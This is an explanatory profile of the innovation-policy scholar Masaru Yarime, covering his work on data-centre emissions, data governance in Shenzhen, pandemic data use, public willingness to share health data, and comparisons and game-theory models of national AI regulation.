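# Masaru Yarime on AI and data governance in Japan and Asia

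## Who is Masaru Yarime, and how did sustainability research lead him to AI?

Masaru Yarime (鎗目雅) is a scholar of innovation policy at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Most of his research concerns energy, cities and the environment. Over the past decade he has also studied data, and then artificial intelligence, mostly with co-authors. He is now one of two directors of HKUST's AI Ethics and Governance Lab.

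### Training and career

Yarime trained as a chemical engineer, with a bachelor's degree from the University of Tokyo in 1993 and a master's from the California Institute of Technology in 1995. But in September 1996 he became a research assistant at a United Nations University institute in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, that studied new technologies. In 2003 Maastricht University awarded him a doctorate in the economics and policy of innovation and technological change. These dates come from *鎗目 雅*, his entry in researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers.

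Yarime returned to Tokyo before finishing his doctorate, taking a junior research post at the university in October 2001. In April 2005 he became a senior research fellow at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, a research body under Japan's education and science ministry, where he stayed for a year. He then became an associate professor in the University of Tokyo's graduate programme in sustainability science, and in 2013 he transferred to its Graduate School of Public Policy to work on the governance of science and technology. In January 2017 he moved to Hong Kong to join the School of Energy and Environment at City University, and in September 2018 he moved to HKUST.

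He is still an associate professor there, in both the Division of Public Policy and the Division of Environment and Sustainability, and he directs the master's and doctoral research programmes in public policy. He has held an honorary post at University College London since 2014 and a visiting one at Tohoku University since September 2025. HKUST's *Prof. Masaru YARIME* also lists a visiting post at the University of Tokyo, but that post ended in March 2026, according to researchmap.

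Yarime is still better known for his environmental work. HKUST (2026) announced that he was listed under environmental sciences in Stanford University's list of the top 2% of scientists.

### Sustainability science and innovation systems

Sustainability science is the study of how societies and the natural environment affect each other, with the aim of solving practical problems such as climate change or water shortage. Its researchers borrow from many disciplines and often work directly with city governments, companies and residents. Yarime has worked in sustainability science and helped to build it. In 2012 he and seven co-authors published a paper on how universities could establish the field, and he later contributed to an assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

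Yarime brought from his doctorate the idea of an innovation system, the firms, universities, agencies and rules that together produce new technology. On this view, a good invention needs the rest of the system to support it. A fuel-cell car, for example, is of little use without hydrogen stations, but nobody will build the stations without safety rules and some prospect of customers, and the customers are waiting for the cars. Researchers therefore study the links between the parties and what blocks them. Yarime applied this approach to electric and hybrid vehicles in Japan in a 2012 paper with Hans Pohl, and later to solar power in Thailand and to fuel-cell vehicles.

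Suppose a city wants to cut its electricity use at peak hours. The utility holds the meter readings, carmakers hold the charging records of electric vehicles, and landlords know how their buildings use power. If they cannot or will not share this data, the sensors and software achieve little. This is a problem of data governance, the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, hold, share and use data, and for what purpose.

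Yarime's focus shifted in stages. The Social Science Research Council's *Masaru Yarime* records a 2014 Abe Fellowship, a research award, to compare how universities, industry and government collaborate on innovation in Japan, Europe and the United States. In 2017 he published a paper on "data-intensive approaches to innovation for sustainability" in smart cities, which use sensors, networks and data analysis to run services such as transport and energy. By then his broader interest was data-driven innovation, the new products, services and policies that depend on collecting, combining and analysing large amounts of data.

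That work led Yarime to AI, partly through Gleb Papyshev, who became his most frequent co-author on AI regulation. In 2021 they published a paper on digital twins, which are computer models of a city, and on how to generate artificial data about urban traffic. A year later they were writing about the ethics and regulation of AI. Yarime still uses the older framework. According to HKUST, he gave a plenary talk in December 2025 on governing the risks of generative AI, which produces text and images, and treated financial services and healthcare as innovation systems.

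### The lab and the language of AI governance

Yarime co-directs the AI Ethics and Governance Lab, part of HKUST's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, with Janet Hsiao, a cognitive scientist who works on making AI systems explain their decisions. According to HKUST's *AI Ethics and Governance Lab*, its members combine computer science, psychology, philosophy and public policy, and compare Eastern and Western approaches to AI. The affiliated members include Papyshev and the lab's founding director, the political scientist Kellee Tsai, who has since moved to Northeastern University. Keith Chan, an economist who uses game theory to study regulation and who has also written with Yarime, is a core member. The environmental interest is a formal part of the lab's work, since one of its five stated research questions is how technology and policy can foster "sustainability innovation".

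Yarime contributed to the World Economic Forum's 2023 recommendations on generative AI. In October 2025, he moderated a panel on credibility and accountability with members from universities, Hong Kong's securities regulator and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the programme of HKUST's *High-Level Forum on Generative AI Governance and Cultural Co-Creation* (2025).

Soft law means guidelines, principles and standards that set expectations but that the state cannot directly enforce. A government may choose it when a technology is changing too quickly for detailed legislation, or when it wants to avoid discouraging investment. Agile governance is the Japanese government's term for rules that officials continually review and revise as they learn about a technology and its effects. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators approve a trial of a new technology or business model, limited in time and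 scope, and can use the results when revising the rules. For instance, a company might run delivery robots on a few streets for a few months while officials watch for problems.

### Data centres and the six-hub study

Yarime has written about how AI can help environmental policy, most recently in a short 2026 chapter on data governance and climate change for a volume from Microsoft and the Veolia Institute. Since 2024 he has also published three papers on the environmental effects of data centres and cloud computing, with Ian Varela Soares, who wrote his doctorate at HKUST, and the energy researcher Magdalena Klemun. Data centres are buildings full of computers, which need electricity both to run and to stay cool. AI models run in them, and customers use much of that computing over the internet as cloud services. The papers cover the sector as a whole and treat AI as one reason for its growth.

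The first of them, *Balancing the Trade-off between Data Center Development and Its Environmental Impacts* (2024), compares six hubs: Singapore, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom. Its three authors used qualitative content analysis, which involves reading texts closely and sorting the findings into categories. Soares (2025) defines the three categories they used in his doctoral thesis, *Mitigating Cloud Computing Emissions at the National Level*. A disruptive response, or moratorium, halts new licences, an adjustment sets stricter standards, and continuation lets building go on despite the environmental impact. For each hub, the authors then assessed how far policy had changed, how long the change lasted and what happened to the pace of construction.

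All six places adapted their strategies, but only two adopted long-term measures in the form of stricter environmental standards, according to a summary by HKUST (2024). Moratoria stabilised resource use in the short term. Continuation could keep costs down but met opposition. Moratoria can also make a government's plans for digital infrastructure less credible, according to Deployment Lab's *New paper in Environmental Science and Policy on policy responses*. Soares, Yarime and Klemun therefore recommend them only as a temporary measure, alongside stricter standards, better forecasts of energy demand and planning across regions, so that data centres are built where there is electricity for them. Because the comparison covers only six cases and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period, it is better evidence of what followed the moratoria than of their effects.

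Singapore is the clearest example of the disruptive response. Its data centres use more than 7% of the city-state's electricity, according to Digital Watch's *Environmental concerns threaten Singapore’s data center growth*, and the hot, humid climate makes cooling expensive. In 2019 the government halted new projects. It began accepting applications again in July 2022, with new sustainability requirements and, as TeleGeography's *The Data Center Sector* reported, an expected cap on total capacity. The first awards under this pilot scheme totalled only 80 megawatts, shared among four operators, according to JLL's *How government initiatives are impacting data centers*.

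In June 2023 the government's infocomm regulator also issued guidelines for running data centres safely at 26 degrees Celsius or more. Ashurst's *Lessons from Singapore Data Centres* notes that cooling can take up to 40% of a Singapore data centre's energy. Keeping the rooms warmer therefore saves both power and money. In the 2024 study's terms, Singapore had moved from disruption to something close to adjustment.

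By June 2025 data centre construction was growing again. Winston Chow, a professor of urban climate, and his collaborators thought the new conditions were not enough and warned that the expansion could undermine Singapore's wider move to clean energy. Singapore Management University (2025) reported their view that the industry should stop judging itself by operating efficiency and look at its material impact over a data centre's whole life and along its supply chain.

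European policy has also moved towards building. According to *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy*, the European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the continent's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to speed up building permits. A separate proposal from December 2025 would exempt many technology projects from environmental assessment. If both pass, the Netherlands, Ireland and Germany will find it harder to keep the restrictions the 2024 study recommends.

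### Who is responsible for the emissions of the cloud?

Malaysia and Indonesia gained data centres as a side effect of Singapore's pause. A company in Singapore can rent computing from across the border, and the emissions then appear in another country's accounts. Soares, Yarime and Klemun addressed this problem in a 2025 paper in *Climate Policy* on why estimates of cloud emissions are inaccurate.

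They identify four sources of error, which Soares lists as emission factors, methods, data sources and boundary definitions. An emission factor is the amount of greenhouse gas released for each unit of electricity, and it varies greatly between power grids. Boundary definitions determine what the estimate includes, such as whether it counts the manufacture of the servers or only the power they use. Their main criticism is of the standard, location-based method, which assigns emissions to the country where the data centre stands. They propose assigning emissions to the country where people use the service, so if a data centre in Germany serves a customer in the Netherlands, the emissions would count as Dutch rather than German. According to a summary by HKUST (2025), they also suggest making the figures more reliable through stricter reporting rules, eco-labels and carbon border adjustments,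 which are charges on imports based on the emissions from producing them.

The three then tried out the method with colleagues in Sweden. *Estimating cross-border cloud computing emissions* (Soares, Furberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the electricity used by data centres and telecommunications networks in Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands from 2017 to 2022 went to cloud services, and divides that share into domestic use, exports and imports. About 75% of Germany's cloud footprint came from domestic use. In Ireland, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon run very large sites for customers across Europe, about 85% came from serving users abroad. The Dutch flows were more even.

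German data centres used 60% less electricity for each unit of data in 2022 than in 2017, yet the cloud's contribution to national electricity consumption grew by roughly 250% over that period, to just over 1% of the total. This supports Chow's point that efficiency is a poor guide to the overall burden.

The percentages for each country are less certain than they look. Nobody publishes where cloud data goes, so Soares and colleagues used the value of trade in digital services as a stand-in. This assumes that every euro of services carries the same amount of data, but a bank transfer involves very little data for its value and a streamed film involves a lot. Ireland serves many business and financial clients, so the method may overstate the energy behind its exports. Changing the assumed split of cloud use between companies and households also shifts the German and Dutch totals by around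 35%. Soares and colleagues argue that the broad contrast still holds, because Ireland came out as an exporter in every year and under both their high and low estimates. That seems fair, but it supports the ranking of the countries more than the figure of 85%.

The missing data also complicates remedies such as a carbon border adjustment on cloud services, which would require officials to know which country's data centres had served which customers. Operators keep that information private for competitive reasons, and they constantly shift work between sites. The 2026 paper therefore focuses its practical proposals on the host country, because officials there can at least see the building and its power connection. The host country could require data centres above a threshold, for example 50 megawatts of peak demand, to pay into a fund for the electricity grid, invest in nearby renewable power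 and report their energy use every year.

The data stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so none of these figures covers the recent boom in AI. Soares and colleagues warn against using them for forecasts. They instead cite a projection that data centres in the United States, which used 3% to 5% of the country's electricity in 2023, could use 7% to 12% by 2028, in part because of AI.

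## How does Yarime think data should be shared and protected?

Yarime's work on data governance starts from people's reluctance to share data. He argues that the parties holding a city's data have different interests and will not hand it over merely because society would benefit. University researchers and city departments, like cloud operators, may keep useful data to themselves. A researcher may want to publish before rivals see the figures, and a department may have nobody to put its records in order.

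### Why open data is not enough

Open data is data that anyone may use and pass on. In *Facilitating data-intensive approaches to innovation for sustainability*, Yarime (2017) examined how it could help smart cities and the obstacles it faced. According to a summary, Science Trends' *Data-intensive Approaches To Creating Innovation For Sustainable Smart Cities*, he expected open data to help researchers combine findings from different fields, check each other's results and avoid repeating work. He also expected it to let citizens see more of how their governments make policy. But organisations were still sharing little, and much of the data needed cleaning. Incompatible standards were another obstacle. If a water company and a housing department record addresses differently, for example, nobody can easily match leaks to buildings.

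Data also differs from one field to another. Hospital records identify people, for example, unlike air-quality readings. Yarime therefore proposed sorting urban data from fields such as energy, water, health and transport into "regimes" to help policymakers choose suitable legal tools. Governments could use legislation and regulations, while private parties could use contracts, common licences or waivers of their rights. He also called for safe spaces for experiments, an idea he later pursued through regulatory sandboxes.

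In *Data-Driven Innovation for Smart Cities*, Yarime (2019) put more weight on incentives. He argued that, before designing a policy, officials need to understand what researchers, companies and public agencies each gain or lose by disclosing what they know. He also did not want everything to be open, and expected innovation to come from combining published science with the closed data and unpublished know-how of researchers and companies.

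Yarime once opened a lecture on data governance by asking whether data is oil or sunlight, according to his host, Huazhong University of Science and Technology. The Economist's earlier article *Are data more like oil or sunlight?*, from February 2020, explains the economics behind the question. Many people can use the same data without using it up, but a holder can lock others out, for instance by encrypting it. Data can therefore be a private good like oil, a public good like sunlight or a "club good", which members share under agreed rules.

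Neither oil nor sunlight is a good comparison for data. Barrels of oil are interchangeable, but the same data may be worthless to one company and valuable to another, so buyers and sellers struggle to agree on a price. Unlike sunlight, good data is expensive to produce and can expose private lives or trade secrets. Yarime's mixture of open and closed data most closely resembles a club good.

He also works on these questions as an editor of Data & Policy, a Cambridge University Press journal, where he has developed special collections on data governance for smart cities and for sustainability. He warns there that organisations could use detailed personal data to nudge individuals into changing their behaviour. In an interview with the journal in September 2024, he stressed the importance of using data analysis in policy decisions, according to HKUST's *Professor Masaru Yarime Discusses Data-Driven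 Innovation in Recent Interview* (2025).

Incentives and ownership were also central to a 2018–2020 project comparing Japan, the United States, Europe and China. *Innovation Systems of Smart Cities* (Yarime, 2022) describes how the project planned to build a database of scientific papers, patents, research consortia and demonstration projects to show who worked with whom, and then to interview people in universities, companies and public bodies. The project also covered intellectual property, including whether databases that involve no creative work need their own legal right, and whether a "data commons" could serve instead.

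The final report lists these issues but gives no separate findings for the four regions, so readers can't tell from it which region handles data best. HKUST also lists a comparison of China, Japan and the United States among his research projects.

### How Shenzhen built its data platforms

Yarime's study of Shenzhen, with Siqi Xie and Ning Luo, is much more concrete. Shenzhen is a centre of China's electronics industry and one of the country's first smart cities. *Institutional Development of Data Governance for Smart Cities in China* (Xie, Luo and Yarime, 2023), a conference draft, draws on government documents, including internal ones from the district of Nanshan, and on two interviews with Tencent's cloud business. Tencent is a technology company that builds systems for the city. The final version of the paper appeared in a journal in 2024.

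Shenzhen began moving public services online in the 2000s, but its departments could not see each other's data. The services also left out most of the city's migrant workers, who lacked a local hukou, or household registration. In 2013 the government proposed a project called Zhi Wang ("net weaving"). Community workers in 15,000 small areas collected information with mobile devices and fed it into a single database on the population, housing and public events.

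New rules in 2015 then settled who controlled government data. The municipality owns the data its departments collect, the department that collected it manages it, and other departments may use it. Departments share data by default and need special approval to withhold any. Shenzhen could therefore order reluctant departments to share, which it could not do so easily with companies or residents.

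The city later set up an open data platform, where companies, researchers and citizens can obtain data from education, finance, labour and transport agencies. Technology companies did much of the building. Under a general contract, a large company such as Tencent or Huawei was responsible to the government for a whole project and could hire specialised companies for parts of it. For small projects, the government could buy products directly from companies year by year.

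The companies did not collect the data. They maintained the systems at first, and the government took over the data once the platforms were running steadily. This limited the companies' access to personal information, but the government does not always have enough technical staff to run the systems properly. Outside users need approval and cannot see sensitive personal data, especially data about groups of fewer than 20 people.

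In 2021 China added two national laws. The Data Security Law covers data from collection to use and bases the level of protection on the data's type and importance. The Personal Information Protection Law restricts, among other things, what public bodies and companies may do with images from cameras in public places. Shenzhen's Data Regulations, issued in July 2021, focus more on putting data to use. They create a framework for data markets and give individuals rights over their personal data. They also count data as public if it serves a public purpose, even when it comes from a private company. That year the city also planned a pilot to measure the economic value of data as part of its official statistics.

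### What failed in Shenzhen

Companies and residents still had too little reason to share data. In *Data Governance for Smart Cities in China*, a policy brief on the study, Yarime (2024) notes that companies hesitate to exchange data because they find it hard to judge what it is worth. The regulations leave open how much the government should pay for company data and whether individuals may profit when someone sells theirs. Definitions of personal data also vary between rules, so it is harder for companies to know what they may share. Xie and colleagues also saw few incentives for people to make sure the information they provide is accurate.

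Residents often don't know what data the city collects about them or why. There are also no well-established institutions to ensure that public bodies use the data only to provide public services. In their draft, Xie and colleagues classed citizen participation in Zhi Wang as "tokenism", because residents could comment and complain but had no part in running the system. They considered this the most that a top-down project could achieve. The 2024 version drops the label but still describes citizens' engagement as "very limited".

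The evidence is strongest on how the city built its systems, since it comes from the government and one of its main suppliers. The research included no interviews with residents, so the conclusion that they are poorly informed is a judgement from documents and is worth checking with a survey.

### Personal data in the pandemic

COVID-19 made the use of personal data much more urgent. In 2021 the Social Science Research Council published Yarime's essay *Data for evidence-based decision-making in crisis*, about how East Asian governments had responded to the pandemic. He distinguishes four kinds of data: data that does not involve people, totals for a population, individual records with identifying details removed, and data that identifies a person. Data about individuals' movements and health was the most intrusive, but it was especially useful because it allowed officials to isolate particular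 people and perhaps avoid locking down a whole city.

Taiwan used GPS to track people in quarantine. Hong Kong required people in home quarantine to wear wristbands that monitored their location, and published an online map of infections with each patient's age, sex and home address. South Korea traced contacts through mobile phones, surveillance cameras and credit card records. Phone apps in mainland China assigned people colour codes that determined whether they could move freely.

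Singapore's TraceTogether app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. The government also gave wearable devices to vulnerable older people who might not use a mobile phone, and managed the data centrally. Use was not mandatory, but about 65% of the population had joined by mid-December 2020. The government faced criticism when it admitted that police could use the data in criminal investigations.

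Japan did far less with personal data, partly because privacy rules made it hard to trace people through GPS or card records. Its COCOA app also used Bluetooth to warn people who had been near someone infected. The app did not record phone numbers or locations, and kept records of possible contacts on the user's phone for 14 days before deleting them. Only 15% of the population had installed it by October 2020, and many infected users never entered their test results.

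Yarime concludes that using personal data can be effective against a pandemic. He notes that by the end of May 2021 Singapore had recorded 10,606 cases per million people and South Korea 2,746, compared with 66,335 in the United Kingdom and 100,495 in the United States. This is weak evidence, because the countries also differed in border controls, mask-wearing and testing, and Japan had fewer recorded cases per head than Singapore despite using little personal data. The comparison is more useful for understanding adoption, since it shows that strong privacy protection alone did not persuade people to use an app.

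Yarime's recommendations apply beyond the pandemic. He thought agencies should specify which data they need and for what purpose, meet the conditions for access and respect limits on use. He thought companies that hold useful data should have some incentive to provide it. He also wanted governments to agree on how to handle travellers' data across borders, which was difficult even within the region. Hong Kong's privacy law, for example, contains a general ban on sending personal data abroad, but it had never come into force.

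### Who is willing to share health data?

In *Behavioural perspectives on personal health data sharing and app design*, Li, Yarime and three colleagues (2025) later studied what makes people willing to share personal data. They surveyed adults in Hong Kong and London in November 2023, received 2,774 responses and analysed 2,322, of which 1,308 were from Hong Kong and 1,014 from London. Participants saw a short privacy policy and a mock-up of an app that would use their personal data to give health advice. Half saw a version for COVID-19 and half saw one for respiratory health in general, but the version they saw made no significant difference.

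Participants then rated their willingness to use the app on a five-point scale. They also answered questions about their understanding of data use, their control over it, their health worries and their trust in various organisations. The researchers used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each factor goes with willingness when the others are held constant.

Living in London rather than Hong Kong was associated with a 0.392-point increase in willingness to share data. About 60% of London participants were willing to share data with an app if a government health agency had developed it or could see the data, while about 60% of Hong Kong participants were unwilling. Some Hong Kong participants wrote that they feared government surveillance or doubted that anyone would be punished for a leak. Women were less willing than men overall.

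Direct control over their data made a significant difference to people's willingness to use the app in London but not in Hong Kong, where trust in those who would have access mattered more. That seems plausible, because privacy settings offer little comfort to someone who expects the organisation to ignore them. In both cities, people were more willing to use the app if they felt they understood how it used their data, but feeling that they understood the privacy risks made no significant difference.

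Trust in the source of the advice also mattered. Participants trusted medical experts more than AI, and trust in experts was two to three times as strongly associated with willingness as trust in AI was. Li and colleagues therefore recommend having doctors help design AI health apps and check the apps' advice, and setting clear standards for the AI. They also propose letting users choose exactly what to share and with whom, and exploring data trusts, in which people decide collectively how others may use their data.

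The gap between the cities may be partly due to how participants were recruited. The Hong Kong participants answered an email from a public opinion institute, whereas the Londoners came through a website that pays people to take surveys and may have been more used to giving out information. The app was also hypothetical. Answers to such questions vary widely. *Worldwide willingness to share health data high but privacy, consent and transparency* (2025), an analysis of 65 articles, put average willingness at 77%, with individual results ranging from 24% to 100%.

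### Protection from the state and from companies

Rules meant to increase data use may give people too little protection from whoever holds their data. Shenzhen's default sharing solved a problem for officials, but it also let departments use personal information that residents had given to a different department. In an independent study, *Big Data Dreams and Reality in Shenzhen*, Große-Bley and Kostka (2021) likewise describe a "creeping centralisation of data" in the city. In Singapore, people joined a contact-tracing scheme and then learned that the police could use the records.

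Yarime accepts much of this objection. In his 2024 brief, he argues that requiring officials to obtain consent does not limit the government's power enough. Outsiders cannot see how officials acquire and manage data, so they would struggle to detect or prosecute misuse. But he thinks protecting data can also support its use. In his SSRC essay, he argues that clear and consistent rules make people more confident about sharing data, and the Hong Kong survey results are consistent with that.

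Yarime's work with others also suggests some practical safeguards. Li and colleagues suggest independent audits and ways for people to seek redress. In the 2023 draft, Xie and colleagues suggest that Shenzhen's residents could help regulate how the city uses their data, and even vote on what it is used for. These ideas are more demanding than consent, but they depend on someone being able to overrule the authorities. Yarime's brief on Shenzhen does not identify a body with that power.

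Protecting people from companies can also give the state more control. Shenzhen limited its contractors' access to data by taking it over, and the 2023 draft goes further, proposing that state-owned companies process it. The published version calls only for a balance between using the companies' technology and preventing abuse.

The draft also describes a decentralised alternative, in which data stays in separate databases and services connect to it with residents' consent. This would avoid giving either the government or one company control of all the data. COCOA went further by leaving contact records on people's phones, but officials therefore could not use them for the detailed models of infection that Yarime hoped personal data would make possible.

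## How do governments differ over AI, and how strict should regulation be?

Governments began publishing national AI strategies in 2017. These documents set out what the state intends to do about AI, for example by training engineers, funding laboratories or drafting laws. Papyshev and Yarime (2023) compared 31 of them in *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* to see what role each government planned for itself. In *Balancing the tradeoff between regulation and innovation for artificial intelligence*, Chan, Papyshev and Yarime (2024) used a mathematical model to study how strict the rules for AI companies should be.

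### Coding and counting the strategies

Papyshev and Yarime found 41 strategies through three public databases. They dropped seven because they could find no English text, and three more, from Spain, France and Slovakia, because those covered more than AI. Of the 31 that remained, 17 came out in 2019, and 16 came from members of the European Union.

They first coded the documents by hand, sorting passages about what the government does into 13 functions of the state. Only human capital, meaning the education and recruitment of skilled people, appeared in every strategy. Ethics, research and regulation were also common, but fewer than a third of the strategies discussed national security or international cooperation.

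Papyshev and Yarime then sorted the 13 functions into three themes:

- **Development:** research, AI in public services, digital infrastructure, and national challenges such as healthcare.
- **Control:** ethics, regulation, data and national security.
- **Promotion:** human capital, support for private companies, public awareness of AI, international cooperation and financial support.

They calculated the share of each strategy's functions that fell under each theme. For example, four of the eight functions in Ireland's strategy were under promotion, so its promotion share was 50%.

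Hand coding depends on the coder's judgement, so Papyshev and Yarime also used topic modelling, in which software groups words that often occur together. Their method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and estimates how much of the document belongs to each. If "rights", "trust" and "privacy" often appeared in the same strategies, the software would probably put them in one topic. The software has no information about what the words mean, so a person has to read the lists and name the topics. Papyshev and Yarime settled on three, which they also named development, control and promotion.

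Finally, they averaged the two sets of percentages and put each country in the group with the highest result. For Lithuania, the calculation looks like this:

| Lithuania | Development | Control | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand coding | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Topic model | 34% | 29% | 35% |
| Average | 27% | 34.5% | 37.5% |

Promotion came out highest, so Lithuania joined the promotion group.

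### How Asia divides

China, Japan and South Korea are in the development group, along with Russia and several European countries from the former Soviet bloc. In these countries, the state chooses a direction for the technology and gets companies and researchers to follow it, though it does not build everything itself. Singapore and India are in the promotion group with the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia. Governments there train people and support companies but leave more of the decisions to the private sector. Papyshev and Yarime compare this approach partly to self-regulation, in which companies set and police their own standards, and warn that the approach could let a few large firms take over the market.

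The control group consists mainly of EU members, along with Norway, Mexico and Uruguay, and includes no Asian country. These governments put protection from risk ahead of innovation. Their approach is closest to command and control, in which the state sets and enforces binding rules.

The groupings are less firm than the percentages suggest. Lithuania would have moved to the control group if Papyshev and Yarime had counted one fewer promotion function in its strategy. The two methods can also give very different results. The topic model assigned more than 70% of New Zealand's strategy to control, yet the country ended up under promotion, so the hand coding must have strongly favored promotion. The classification of Japan and South Korea under development is more certain, because the topic model alone assigned more than 70% of each country's strategy to that category.

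The hand coding also ignores emphasis, counting a function once whether a strategy gives it a sentence or a chapter. Promotion has an advantage too, because it contains five functions while the other themes have four, and every strategy mentions one of those five, human capital.

The topic model is a weaker check on the hand coding than it seems. Four statistical measures helped narrow down the number of topics, but the authors chose three because larger numbers were harder to interpret. They also named the topics themselves, so the match with their three themes is not very surprising. The paper also mistakenly gives the frequency of several functions out of 34 documents, although it analysed 31. The extra three are probably the Spanish, French and Slovak strategies, since removing seven documents from 41 leaves 34. The error would change the frequencies slightly but need not affect the groups.

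### One group, several kinds of regulation

A government can publish a strategy without funding it or passing any laws, so what the East Asian countries and Russia did later is a useful test of what the grouping can predict.

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, describes South Korea's approach to risk as more expansive than Japan's or Taiwan's. The Korean rules cover "high-impact" systems that could harm people's lives, safety or rights, and also treat the amount of computing power used to train a system as a sign of risk. Japan relies more on existing laws and non-binding guidelines.

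But South Korea still promotes AI development while regulating it. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 required public bodies to give AI products and services priority consideration, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The government also spent the law's first year more on guidance than on punishment. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised this approach as a model for other countries, as 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, though AWS sells AI services and so has an interest in gentle enforcement.

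Critics also say the law does not make clear who has which duties, or how victims can get redress when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident, as 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. South Korea's separate national AI ethics principles, announced in August 2026, have no legal force. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, the government plans to follow them with checklists that organisations apply to themselves.

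China already had binding rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online, when the EU was still debating its AI Act. It has also adapted older internet rules to AI, including those on identity checks and content moderation. Chan and his co-authors class China's approach as stringent. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, describes it as a mix of restriction and help for the industry, a description that also fits Shenzhen's data rules. Russia, in the same development group, relied on voluntary ethical principles.

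The grouping shows more about what governments wanted from AI than about how they would regulate it. A state that leads the development of a technology may regulate it strictly to keep control, or lightly to help its own companies.

Papyshev and Yarime's study was not designed to explain such choices. Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance*, make this criticism of earlier work, including that study, and offer an explanation based on eight countries. They found that, among rich countries, those with strong AI research tend to spread power over AI among companies and local governments, while those with weaker research tend to centralise it. Eight cases are few for such a claim, and they do not include Japan or South Korea. Sun and Chen also measure central control partly by counting national strategies and laws, so a voluntary plan counts as much as a binding statute.

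### A model of strict and light regulation

The 2024 paper examines what governments should do to help consumers. It uses a model from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. The model is based on a comparison of regulatory documents from the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and China.

The government first decides how strictly to regulate AI. Domestic AI companies decide how much to improve their products and how far to exploit their customers. Consumers decide how much to use those products, and can turn to foreign ones instead. Nobody controls the whole outcome, because the government cannot order companies to innovate or make consumers use their products.

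In the paper, exploitation means practices that are legal but that consumers may consider unethical once they find out. Examples include Amazon boosting its own products on its website and the use of language models to write fake news as clickbait. Some of the paper's other examples fit the definition less well, such as pornographic deepfakes, which many countries now prohibit.

In the model, regulatory stringency is the probability that a domestic AI company's exploitative practices are revealed to consumers. This differs from the everyday sense of strict regulation, which might include bans, licences or fines. Chan and his co-authors chose this definition because outsiders find it hard to see what data an AI system collects or what the company does with it. A regulator can measure a factory's pollution much more easily. And if a practice is legal, the main check on the company is customers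 finding out and using the product less.

Suppose a company offers a shopping assistant that secretly steers people towards products that earn the company a commission. Exposing this protects customers, who can then discount the advice or switch to another assistant. But if a better assistant is profitable only because of the hidden commissions, exposing them also gives the company less reason to improve the assistant. This trade-off between consumer protection and innovation depends on how much foreign competition the company faces.

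**When foreign competition is high**, consumers can get good AI products from other countries, so they lose little if domestic companies innovate less. The greater danger is that they trust a domestic product too much and use the better foreign ones too little. Strict regulation is best for consumers in this case because it corrects that mistake and does them little harm.

When foreign competition is low, perhaps because the government keeps foreign companies out, domestic companies can win local customers easily. In the model, each improvement to their algorithms then brings a large gain in market share, which gives them enough incentive to keep innovating under strict regulation. The government can therefore protect consumers without losing much innovation.

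When foreign competition is intermediate, domestic innovation still matters to consumers, but the incentive to innovate is more fragile. Strict regulation could stifle innovation, while minimal regulation would leave consumers open to too much exploitation. A government may therefore do best with lighter rules that let some exploitation go unexposed.

The best level of stringency is thus high when foreign competition is very weak or very strong, and lower in between. Minimal regulation does not maximise consumers' actual welfare at any level of competition, but a government might still choose it to promote innovation or domestic companies' profits. A government might also care about perceived welfare, meaning how well off consumers believe they are. People who do not know about the exploitation may be quite satisfied, and a loosely written rule can then serve as public relations.

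### How far the model can guide policy

The result for low foreign competition is the most open to question. A protected company may gain customers by improving its product, as the model assumes, but it may also see little need to improve when customers have few alternatives. If the second effect is stronger, strict rules put less innovation at risk, but there is also less reason to expect companies to keep their incentive to innovate under those rules. Evidence from protected AI markets would help show which effect is stronger.

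HKUST (2025) summarises the policy advice as a flexible framework in which governments adjust how strictly they regulate to the level of foreign competition and regularly assess the effects. This advice would be hard to follow. The theory does not define the market share at which competition changes from low to intermediate. A country may also have strong foreign chatbots but hardly any foreign medical AI, and would then need a different level of strictness for each. Frequent rule changes could also discourage companies from investing.

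The model is also deliberately limited to products that private companies sell to consumers. It excludes military and national security systems, uses that the law already prohibits, and catastrophic risk. Telling consumers that a system is dangerous may persuade them to stop using it, but would not protect people who never used it from harms such as a cyberattack. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a separate model for safety, which includes both the companies that create general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it, because the effects of rules may depend on which of them the government regulates.

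The model also does not explain why governments chose their existing rules. Chan and his co-authors point out that such choices may be irrational or reflect a country's history and political regime. China's strict rules therefore do not show that China was trying to maximise consumer welfare.

### Rules that cross borders

In the 2024 model, stringency applies to domestic companies. But many countries get their most capable AI systems from abroad, and their laws often cover those systems too. *AI regulatory strategies for digital sovereignty* (Papyshev and Chan, 2026), a later paper that Yarime did not co-write, examines this situation in the EU, where the government has to weigh local companies' market share against access to leading American AI.

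They find that strict regulation is rational only if it burdens foreign companies more than local ones and the foreign companies' technological lead is significant but not overwhelming. This seems to reverse the earlier result, in which lighter rules suited the middle of the range, but the first model is about protecting consumers from domestic companies, while the second is about whether rules can shift market power away from foreign ones. A government should therefore be clear about which problem it is trying to solve before using either model.

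In July 2023, Yarime joined more than 30 academics and UN figures at a workshop on AI governance at the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research. HKUST (2024) says he contributed to the resulting technical note, *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, though he is not one of its four named authors. In the note, Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023) argue that countries cannot regulate AI independently because its risks cross borders. They want the UN to coordinate national and regional efforts, which could otherwise overlap or leave gaps. They also warn that regional organisations, particularly in the Global South, may oppose a global system that ignores their priorities.

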